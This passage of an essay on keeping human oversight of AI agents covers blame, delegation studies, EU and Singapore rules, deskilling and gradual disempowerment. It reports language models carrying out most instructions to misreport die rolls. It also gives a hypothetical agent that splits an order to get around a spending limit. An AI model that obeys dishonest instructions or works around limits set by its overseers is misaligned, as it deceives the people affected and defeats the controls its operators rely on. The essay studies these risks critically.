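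So the gap exists in some cases, but lawmakers can close it. But paying damages doesn't settle who deserves blame, and people often blame the wrong person.

### The moral crumple zone

The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish argues in *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019) that when an automated system fails, the nearest human operator can take the blame despite having had little control over the system. This protects the reputation of the technology and the company behind it, much as a car's crumple zone protects the people inside by absorbing the force of a crash.

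A crash in Tempe, Arizona, in March 2018 shows how this can happen. An Uber test car driving itself hit and killed Elaine Herzberg as she walked her bicycle across the road. Prosecutors found no basis for criminal charges against Uber, but they charged the safety driver, who had been looking at her phone and later pleaded guilty to endangerment. US accident investigators also criticised Uber for supervising its drivers poorly and for doing too little about the inattention that comes from watching a machine that nearly always works.

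The purchasing manager is in a similar position if the order for 60,000 seals was the last of sixty requests that morning. Her name is on the approval, and her employer can truthfully say that a person checked the order. Yet in Anthropic's experiment, 86% of professional testers approved a plainly dangerous command, so most people would probably make the same mistake in her place. The fault lies mainly with whoever decided that one person should review sixty orders in a morning.

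Elish's argument doesn't excuse every approver. If the manager had five orders to review, could see that the usual quantity was 600 and had the power to refuse, most people would reasonably blame her for approving 60,000. Her share of the blame should depend on the time, information and power she had.

### Do people cheat more through a machine?

The mistakes described so far were accidents, but delegation can also make it easier for people to get something dishonest done without explicitly asking for it. Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues (2025) tested this in 13 experiments, reported in *Delegation to artificial intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour*.

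In the first main study, 597 people in the US played a game with ten die rolls. They earned one cent for reporting a 1, two cents for a 2, and so on. The rolls added up to 35, so honest reports would earn 35 cents, while reporting a 6 every time would earn 60 cents. One group reported the rolls themselves. The other three groups instructed a simple program to report for them, with each group using a different method.

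| How people reported | Share who were honest |
|---|---|
| They reported the rolls themselves | about 95% |
| They wrote a rule for each number ("if it's a 2, report a 2") | about 75% |
| They chose example data for the program to learn from | about 50% |
| They set a dial between "maximize accuracy" and "maximize profit" | about 15% |

More people cheated when they could be less precise about the lie. People who wrote rules had to state the false number, while people who used the dial could ask for profit and leave the method to the program. Even among people who wrote explicit rules, honesty fell by 20 percentage points, which Köbis and colleagues had not expected. A second study let 801 people choose whether to delegate. About half did, and their results were nearly the same.

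The 15% needs some care because only one of the dial's seven settings counted as honest, so someone who moved it a single notch out of curiosity counted as a partial cheat. However, the main result also held when the researchers compared the totals that people or their programs reported.

The third study had 390 people write instructions for both a human and a language model, since people usually instruct today's agents in words. About a quarter of the instructions asked for some cheating, roughly the same as with explicit rules and far less than with the dial. The study found no clear sign that people asked machines to cheat more than they asked humans. In a similar game about declaring income for tax, people did ask machines to cheat slightly more. On average, they intended machines to declare 82.9% of the income and human delegates to declare 85.0%.

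Human and AI delegates differed much more. Across the two games, humans carried out only about 25% to 40% of the instructions to cheat fully, although refusing cost them money. The four language models carried out about 95% in the die game and 60% in the tax game. A general reminder about fairness and integrity did little to stop most of the models in the die game. The most effective measure was an explicit ban on misreporting the rolls, placed at the end of the user's instruction. Such bans are hard to use widely because somebody has to write a separate one for each kind of dishonesty.

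The models, which included GPT-4 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, are very old by late 2026 standards, so their rates of obedience may not apply to current agents. The finding about people will probably hold for longer, though only a few cents were at stake. It also matters for responsibility, because a manager who tells an agent to "get the lowest price, whatever it takes" can later deny that she wanted it to invent a rival's quote. If the law excused her because she never asked for the lie, it would reward vague instructions. An agent's logs may at least preserve her exact words, and Köbis and colleagues note that delegating to a machine may leave more evidence than delegating to a person.

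### What the rules require

Liability is settled after harm occurs, but other rules require a person to be involved beforehand. Four of the most relevant are the EU's AI Act (current wording in the European Commission's *Article 14*); Article 22 of the GDPR, the EU's data protection law; Singapore's Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI; and the US Defense Department's Directive 3000.09.

| Rule | What it covers | From when | Operative words |
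|---|---|---|---|
| AI Act, Article 14 | High-risk AI systems | December 2027 or August 2028 | They "can be effectively overseen by natural persons" |
| GDPR, Article 22 | Decisions with legal or similarly significant effects on a person | May 2018 | No decision "based solely on automated processing", with exceptions |
| Singapore's framework | Organisations that use AI agents | January 2026, voluntary | Checkpoints "that require human approval" |
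| Directive 3000.09 | Autonomous weapons of the US military | 2012, revised in January 2023 | "Appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force" |

The AI Act's high-risk rules were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but the National Law Review reports that an amendment in force since 27 July 2026 moved the date for stand-alone systems to 2 December 2027. For AI built into regulated products such as medical devices, the rules apply from 2 August 2028. One reason for the delay is that the technical standards companies need were late, according to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline updated in October 2026. Only one standard had appeared by that month.

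The warehouse agent probably isn't high-risk. The law firm Cuatrecasas lists the eight sensitive areas that qualify, including employment, critical infrastructure and essential services, and buying pump seals doesn't fall under any of them. An agent that shortlisted applicants for warehouse jobs would be high-risk. Under the Commission's draft guidelines, it would still be high-risk if a person approved the shortlist, because the classification depends on what the system is for.

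Article 14 mainly places a duty on the company that builds the system. The company must enable the people in charge to understand the system's limits, notice problems, override its output and stop it. It must also enable them to "remain aware" of automation bias, which can lead a personnel manager to approve every shortlist without reading it. The European Commission's *Article 26* requires the employer to give oversight to people with "the necessary competence, training and authority", and to support them.

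A junior clerk who isn't allowed to reject a shortlist fails this test. A trained manager with full authority who approves everything is harder to judge, because she has every quality on the list but doesn't use them. The word "effectively" should count against her employer, but neither article sets a share of errors she must catch, and being aware of automation bias doesn't prevent it. Companies may not have even this much oversight. The IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, finds that teams often point to an organisational chart and assume it proves they have human oversight.

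The Act requires people to check a system's results in one case, remote biometric identification, such as picking out a face in a crowd. At least two competent people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it, with exceptions for police and border control. For most other high-risk systems, a person must be able to step in but doesn't have to approve each decision.

A high-risk agent may also change as it runs, and *AI Agents Under EU Law* (2026) concludes that it can't currently meet the Act's requirements if its behaviour drifts in ways nobody can trace. A shortlisting agent that remembers past hires might slowly start to favour one kind of applicant, and the manager would then be overseeing a system that no longer fits the description its maker gave her. The paper recommends that providers begin by listing everything the agent can do, the data and systems it touches, and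 the people it affects. Such a list is useful to any company with an agent, even if the law doesn't require one.

The GDPR is stricter about token approval. Where it allows a fully automated decision, for instance with the person's explicit consent, that person can usually still demand human intervention and contest the result. European data protection authorities have warned companies that they can't avoid Article 22 with a "token gesture" of human involvement. The reviewer must have the authority and competence to change the decision and must consider the relevant data. In the SCHUFA case, even a score counted as an automated decision if the lender drew strongly on it. A personnel manager who approves every shortlist without reading it would therefore probably not meet the standard, but outsiders can't easily prove that she never reads them. The rule also protects only people, so it doesn't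 apply to an order for seals.

Singapore's framework lists the occasions when a person should approve: high-stakes decisions, irreversible actions, unusual behaviour and limits that the user has set. The order for 60,000 seals would fall into at least two of these categories. Approving an action without reading the request would meet the wording of "require human approval" but would hardly serve its purpose. Because the framework is voluntary, its main value may be in court, where it could help show what a careful company would have done.

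The US Defense Department's Directive 3000.09 requires "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force," but it doesn't require anyone to approve each attack. A commander can exercise judgment earlier, by deciding where a weapon may operate, for how long and against which targets. The directive also requires senior officials to review many autonomous weapons before development and again before use. These earlier decisions avoid relying on an operator with seconds to decide, whose hurried click wouldn't show that anyone had exercised judgment. A careful decision made days before an attack might be enough, but "appropriate" is vague enough to permit very different amounts of control.

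### Two voluntary standards

More than 100 contributors from 13 countries produced the 2026 Singapore Consensus after a meeting in May. Its companion report on agents concludes that it becomes impossible for people to approve each action as agents carry out longer and more complex chains of actions. The report recommends human decisions at defined points instead, chosen by how risky, reversible and sensitive the action is. Under this approach, an agent can earn more freedom by performing reliably.

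The companion report also recommends that developers build the means for an agent to pause and ask, that deployers decide when it must do so, and that whoever coordinates several agents keep oversight consistent across them. This division could prevent each company from assuming that another one is watching. But it doesn't settle who pays for harm when all of them did their part, and the report acknowledges that methods for attributing responsibility are still at an early stage.

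Microsoft's draft Humanist AI Code of Conduct, from September 2026, covers the company's own models. It ranks human control above capability, autonomy and finishing a task, and requires a model to fail a task rather than work around the rules. Suppose the warehouse is about to run out of seals and the agent needs to buy €6,000 worth, but its limit is €5,000 per order. An agent that prioritized finishing the task would place two orders of €3,000. Under Microsoft's code, it would have to stop and report the problem, even if the shelf stayed empty overnight.

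This is the right priority for an agent with real authority, because a limit is of little use if the agent looks for ways around it, though agents will sometimes fail at tasks because somebody set a limit carelessly. The draft is only a statement of intent so far, since Microsoft had not used it in training when it published it and plans for a revised version to guide development from 2027.

The two standards complement each other. The Consensus sets out where a company should put its checkpoints, but these work only if the agent doesn't look for a way around them. In the warehouse, the agent could reorder 600 seals on its own, but an order for 60,000 would wait for the manager, who would see the usual quantity next to it. If a dispute reached court, her record of catching false orders planted to test her would help to show whether she was reviewing orders or just approving them.

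## Can authority be taken back once it has been handed over?

A company can keep the right to take a decision back from an AI agent but lose some of its ability to do so. For example, a purchasing manager can end her agent's authority in a minute by revoking its login. But if the agent has been doing the ordering for three years, somebody then has to order sixty parts before lunch, and the buyer who knew which suppliers were slow in August may have left.

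*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) makes a similar distinction for whole societies. People can keep formal authority after they have lost effective influence, and the loss is permanent only if they have no realistic means of restoring it. Temporary dependence on software is not enough. For the warehouse, a realistic means of restoring control would include:

- people who can still choose a supplier, or who could learn to before the shelf is empty
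- records that explain what the agent has on order and why it dropped a supplier
- a fallback that works today, such as the simple reorder rule with up-to-date quantities
- enough money and time to work more slowly for a while

A company can check its records and its fallback in an afternoon, but its staff's skills are harder to check because they can fade for years before anybody needs them.

### The ironies of automation

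*Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983) describes why it can be hard for people to take back control from a machine. Designers automate the tasks they know how to automate and leave the operator with the rest, which usually means watching for faults and taking over when the automation fails. An operator who only watches loses her skills for lack of practice, and when a fault occurs she may not know what state the system is in, because she hasn't been running it. The fault is also likely to be difficult, since the automation couldn't handle it.

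Bainbridge also noticed that the first people to supervise an automated plant rely on skills they gained by running it by hand, which their successors won't have. The most successful systems may need the most spending on training, because people rarely have to step in. A manager who ordered parts herself for ten years could probably cope for a week without an ordering agent, but someone hired only to approve the agent's orders might not.

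In *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, Mitchell and colleagues apply this argument to AI agents. When an agent looks for evidence and compares the options, its user practices both skills less, though she needs them to judge its work. Unlike the lapses of attention that build up during a session, this loss of skill doesn't go away after a break.

They also describe a possible feedback loop. Developers train and evaluate models partly on whether users approve of the results. If tired reviewers accept any confident summary, training may reward confidence and produce summaries that are even easier to accept without thought. This is plausible, but they don't measure it.

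One objection is that people will adapt to agents, as they did to search engines. Mitchell and colleagues reply that a search engine returns pages for the user to judge, while an agent takes actions that the user has to authorise. They add that agents are improving faster than people can adapt. This second reply is weaker than the first, because agents may need rescuing less often as they improve.

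### Doctors who got used to AI

The best-known evidence of skill loss comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor examines the bowel with a camera. AI can mark possible growths on the screen. Budzyń and colleagues (2025) studied 19 experienced doctors at four Polish centres, comparing colonoscopies done without AI in the three months before and the three months after the centres introduced it. *Augmentation or erosion?* reports that the doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can become cancerous, in 28.4% of 795 patients before and 22.4% of 648 patients after, a drop of 6 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5).

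The study did not assign patients at random, so something other than AI may have caused the drop. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) collects the published criticisms. The patients before and after differed in ways that affect detection, and the number of adenomas per colonoscopy did not fall significantly. An earlier randomised trial had found that this type of AI didn't improve detection, which makes it harder to explain why doctors would depend on it.

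A Norwegian trial came closer to testing whether doctors can take a task back. *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) reports how often each of 13 doctors found a polyp of at least 5 mm, over 5,013 colonoscopies done before they had AI, while they used it, and after the researchers removed it.

| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
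|---|---|---|---|
| 7 inexperienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| 6 experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

Neither group changed significantly between the first phase and the last. Six doctors got worse, five got better and two stayed about the same. Pedersen and colleagues point out that the Polish doctors were still using AI for other patients when the researchers measured their unassisted work. Any loss of skill might therefore disappear once the AI is gone.

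This is reassuring, but the trial was too small to rule out a loss. For the experienced doctors, the results are consistent with anything from a fall of about five percentage points, nearly as large as the Polish one, to a rise of about two. By the end, the inexperienced doctors had up to two more years of practice, which could have hidden a loss.

The colonoscopy studies may understate how much skill people lose when they delegate a whole task. Doctors who use AI during colonoscopies still steer the camera and look at the screen, so they keep practising most of the skill, while a manager whose agent does all the ordering gets no practice at ordering.

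### Programmers who never learn the skill

Studies of programmers mostly measure whether people learn new skills, not whether experts lose old ones. In January 2026, Anthropic published a randomised trial by Shen and Tamkin in which 52 mostly junior software engineers used an unfamiliar code library, with or without AI. According to *Vibe Coding* (2026), the AI group finished about two minutes sooner, which was not a significant difference, but scored 17 percentage points lower on a quiz immediately afterwards. The four engineers who delegated most averaged below 40%, while five who asked the AI for explanations averaged above 65%. These subgroups are tiny, and the engineers chose how to use the AI.

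*Your Programming Students' Cognition with ChatGPT* (2026) reports a similar trade-off among 55 students. Those with AI scored 89% on a coding task, compared with 69% for those without it. But on a test two days later of what they remembered, the AI group scored 39% and the other group scored 52%. People remember less of code they didn't write, so this is weaker evidence about the students' general ability.

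The effect also appears outside programming. *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026) summarises trials by Liu and colleagues (2026), with 1,222 participants, in which AI help improved people's immediate results but made them worse at working alone afterwards. The harm was concentrated among those who asked for solutions instead of hints. In an experiment with logic puzzles, *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (2026) found that people asked for help more often when it cost them less, and that those who asked did worse once help was no longer available. But *Epistemic Transfer in AI-Assisted Verification* (2026) cites an experiment by Karny and colleagues (2024) that detected no later loss of skill, so the result depends on the task and the kind of help.

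*When the Scaffold Stays On* (Yao, 2026) followed 10,419 users of a competitive programming site from 2018 to 2025. Yao could not observe who used AI, so the study relied on signs of it, such as solving more problems at the first attempt. After ChatGPT's release, users with stronger signs of AI use improved more slowly, gaining about 18 fewer rating points, or 6% of the average gain. There was no significant slowdown among users who had also qualified for contests that ban AI. Yao suggests that these users practised with AI without letting it do the work for them. That fits the data, but other differences between people who reach elite contests and people who don't could also explain the result.

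Some people keep what they gain from AI when they no longer have access to it. Yao describes a call centre where workers who had used an AI assistant still handled chats faster during its outages than they had before they got it. He also cites a three-month experiment with patent lawyers, in which senior lawyers who had used AI later did better than the control group on a task without it. Junior lawyers showed no average gain, but their scores were more often either good or poor.

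There is fairly good evidence that people learn less from a task when AI does it for them, but much weaker evidence that experts lose skills they already have. The first effect may matter more for taking authority back in ten years, when today's experts will have retired. A company could keep all its current buyers competent and still have nobody able to replace them.

People can also be unwilling to go back to working without AI even if they still have the skill. In METR's second trial, one programmer completed none of the tasks that had to be done without AI. Another compared working without it to crossing a city on foot after getting used to taking an Uber. Both cases suggest that going back is hard and gets harder as people get used to faster work, though neither proves that the programmer had forgotten how to code.

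### When companies brought people back

The Swedish payments company Klarna announced in February 2024 that its AI assistant, built with OpenAI, had handled two thirds of customer service chats in its first month, doing the work of 700 full-time staff. In May 2025, Klarna's chief executive, Sebastian Siemiatkowski, told Bloomberg that focusing too much on cost had lowered quality. Klarna began recruiting people again so that customers could always reach a person.

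Several things made it easier for Klarna to move customer service chats from its AI assistant back to people. Klarna had never stopped using people for the chats that the assistant didn't handle, so it still had staff who knew the work. Chats also arrive one at a time, so it could move some back without switching the assistant off. And new customer service staff take much less time to train than surgeons. Klarna kept the assistant, so it returned only part of the authority.

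Commonwealth Bank of Australia announced 45 job cuts when it introduced a voice bot to answer calls, then reversed them weeks later, in August 2025. The union reported that calls were increasing and that team leaders were having to answer phones. Because only weeks had passed, the bank could offer the same people their jobs back, which it could hardly have done three years later.

Both companies acted within about 15 months, so their experience is little evidence of what happens after a long delegation. Google's cooling software is a better model for long delegations because the old rules can be restored at any time.

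### Why pilots still practise by hand

Airlines have had decades to deal with Bainbridge's problem. In June 2009, ice blocked the speed sensors of an Air France jet over the Atlantic, and the autopilot switched off. The aircraft could still fly, but the crew put it into a stall from which it never recovered, and all 228 people on board died. French investigators found that the copilots had received no training in flying by hand at high altitude with unreliable speed readings.

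Since 2019, US rules have required airline pilots to train in a simulator to fly by hand at low speed and without reliable speed readings, and to recover from stalls. The US regulator has also encouraged airlines to let pilots fly by hand on ordinary flights when conditions allow.

Practising the physical steps of a task may not be enough to preserve the ability to do it. In 2014, the psychologist Stephen Casner and colleagues reported on 16 airline pilots who flew a Boeing 747 simulator with different amounts of automation. The pilots' control of the aircraft had held up fairly well, even though many seldom practised it. They had more trouble recognising failed instruments and keeping track of where they were without a map display. By analogy, a purchasing manager is more likely to forget how to judge a supplier than how to fill in an order form.

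Mitchell and colleagues recommend that people who oversee agents regularly do the underlying work without AI. If the manager placed a random 5% of orders by hand, she would do 50 of every 1,000. At 15 minutes each and $60 an hour, this would cost $750, a quarter of the $3,000 it costs to review all 1,000. It would also give the company a continuing record of how well a person does the job.

The comparison with aviation is limited because regulators can ground an airline that skips training, but nobody requires a warehouse to practise ordering seals. A company under pressure to cut costs could easily drop those 50 orders, because nothing would go wrong until it needed the skill.

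### Gradual disempowerment

The same pressure could act on a whole society. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, argue that people could permanently lose control of the economy, culture and government without any AI seizing power. Their argument runs roughly as follows:

1. Companies and states that let AI decide are faster and cheaper than those that keep people in charge, so the cautious ones fall behind or copy them.
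2. Institutions come to need fewer workers, officials and soldiers.
3. Institutions serve people partly because they need them, so they now have less reason to.
4. Each institution that stops serving people makes the others harder to correct. For example, a company can use its profits from AI to lobby the government that regulates it.
5. Eventually people have too little money and influence to reverse the process.

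No single decision has to be harmful. Each one might be as sensible as letting an agent order pump seals overnight.

Companies do face competitive pressure to hand decisions to AI. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) models an economy in which each company profits from using AI whose work nobody has verified, because people can't expand their checking as fast as AI expands its output. But a company can also fall behind its competitors when its systems fail, as Knight Capital's losses showed. And the productivity gains from AI don't yet show clearly in national figures, so a company that keeps its reviewers can still compete. The pressure is probably strongest where someone other than the company bears the losses from its mistakes.

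The second step is a forecast. Kulveit and colleagues note that labour has received about 60% of US GDP for over a century, despite repeated waves of automation. They expect AI to be different because it could also do the new jobs that people would otherwise move into. But people might lose influence before they lose their jobs. *Who's in Charge?* (2026) suggests that teams of people and AI will compete with people working alone before fully autonomous agents do. If the people in those teams mostly follow the AI, as the analysts in the farming trial did, the work may stop reflecting human values while people are still employed to do it.

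To support the third step, Kulveit and colleagues point to states funded by oil revenue, which depend less on taxpayers and can more easily ignore them. Norway is a counterexample, although it was a stable democracy long before it found oil. Its history suggests that strong institutions can survive a change in who pays for them, at least for some decades.

*thoughts on gradual disempowerment*, a set of rough notes on the paper, makes the more basic objection that even if nobody earns a wage, people will still own the companies and the computers, and governments can tax AI profits. On this view, a few people would probably become extremely powerful, rather than everyone losing power. The notes' guess is that all people losing power despite AI being aligned (meaning roughly that it does what people want) is about ten times less likely than extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe caused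 by misaligned AI.

The objection weakens the claim that all of humanity would lose control, but it gives little reassurance to people who own no shares. Taxation might not restore their influence. Kulveit and colleagues argue that people who live on state payments depend on a government that no longer depends on them. Shareholders may also have less control than they seem to, if the AI that runs a company puts the company's growth ahead of their wishes.

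The main objection to the fourth step is that people can resist politically. *How to Count AIs* (2026), a law paper, points out that people will still be able to vote, elect representatives and regulate AI. Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, criticises gradual scenarios for including only feedback that makes matters worse. People also organise when technology threatens them. English textile workers broke machines in 1811 and 1812, and American screenwriters demanded rules on AI in 2023. Jedlička also expects the US, the EU and China to take different paths, which would make a uniform worldwide decline less likely.

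These are good reasons to doubt that people will lose power smoothly. But Jedlička acknowledges that the machine-breakers' direct impact was often short-lived. The screenwriters did better, partly because the studios still needed them, which is the kind of leverage Kulveit and colleagues expect people to lose. People could keep their influence as voters for longer, though politicians might come to rely on AI to tell them what the law is and how to change it. Resistance is therefore more likely to work early, while people still have this leverage.

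The last step in the argument, that the loss of authority would be permanent, has the least support. *thoughts on gradual disempowerment* argues that a slow process gives people time to notice the problem and respond, with AI's help. Kulveit and colleagues answer that people's ability to respond shrinks along with the rest of their influence, and concede that nobody has a concrete, plausible plan to stop the process. The claim can't be tested against history, because every government so far has needed people to run it.

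### Should anyone build fully autonomous agents?

Because authority can be this hard to take back, one answer is never to hand all of it over. In *Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed*, Mitchell, Ghosh and colleagues (2025) examine values such as accuracy, privacy and safety and conclude that the risks to people grow as people give up control. They find many foreseeable harms from full autonomy and no clear benefit, but they accept agents over which people keep some control. Their case is a structured argument about risk, and they don't measure how often harm occurs.

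The main historical example is a false alarm in 1980, when US computers indicated that more than 2,000 Soviet missiles were on their way. Bomber crews rushed to their stations before people compared different warning systems and found the error.

The proposal depends on what counts as "fully autonomous". The paper defines it as being able to write and run code "beyond predefined constraints", but its table of levels requires only that the model create and run new code. Coding agents now do this routinely, usually inside a sandbox, so millions of people already use agents that are fully autonomous by the table's standard. Under the stricter definition, the paper opposes only agents that can go beyond the limits people set, which is much easier to defend.

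Others would rather widen an agent's authority as it proves reliable, which the Singapore Consensus's report on agents recommends. *thoughts on gradual disempowerment* goes further and says it "could be a grave mistake not to hand over control to aligned AI", because people are often selfish, closed-minded and incompetent. This side can also cite the Überlingen collision, which obeying the software would have prevented.

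In 1980, people had other warning systems to consult and enough time to do so, while the controller at Überlingen had neither. Human control seems most worth keeping where people have independent information and time to use it.

The two sides disagree most about what would prove an agent reliable. An agent that performs well in normal trading may not do so during a port strike. If a company widens the agent's authority over five years while its human buyers leave, it may discover the agent's limits only when nobody is left who can take over.

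A company could therefore test itself as well as the agent before each increase in authority. It could switch the agent off for a week, without warning the purchasing team, and see whether the right seals still arrive. If they don't, the company should rebuild its ability to do the work before it delegates any more.

Some decisions would fail this test no matter how well people trained, because they leave too little time for anyone to take over. For those decisions, the software's authority should be as narrow and brief as TCAS's.
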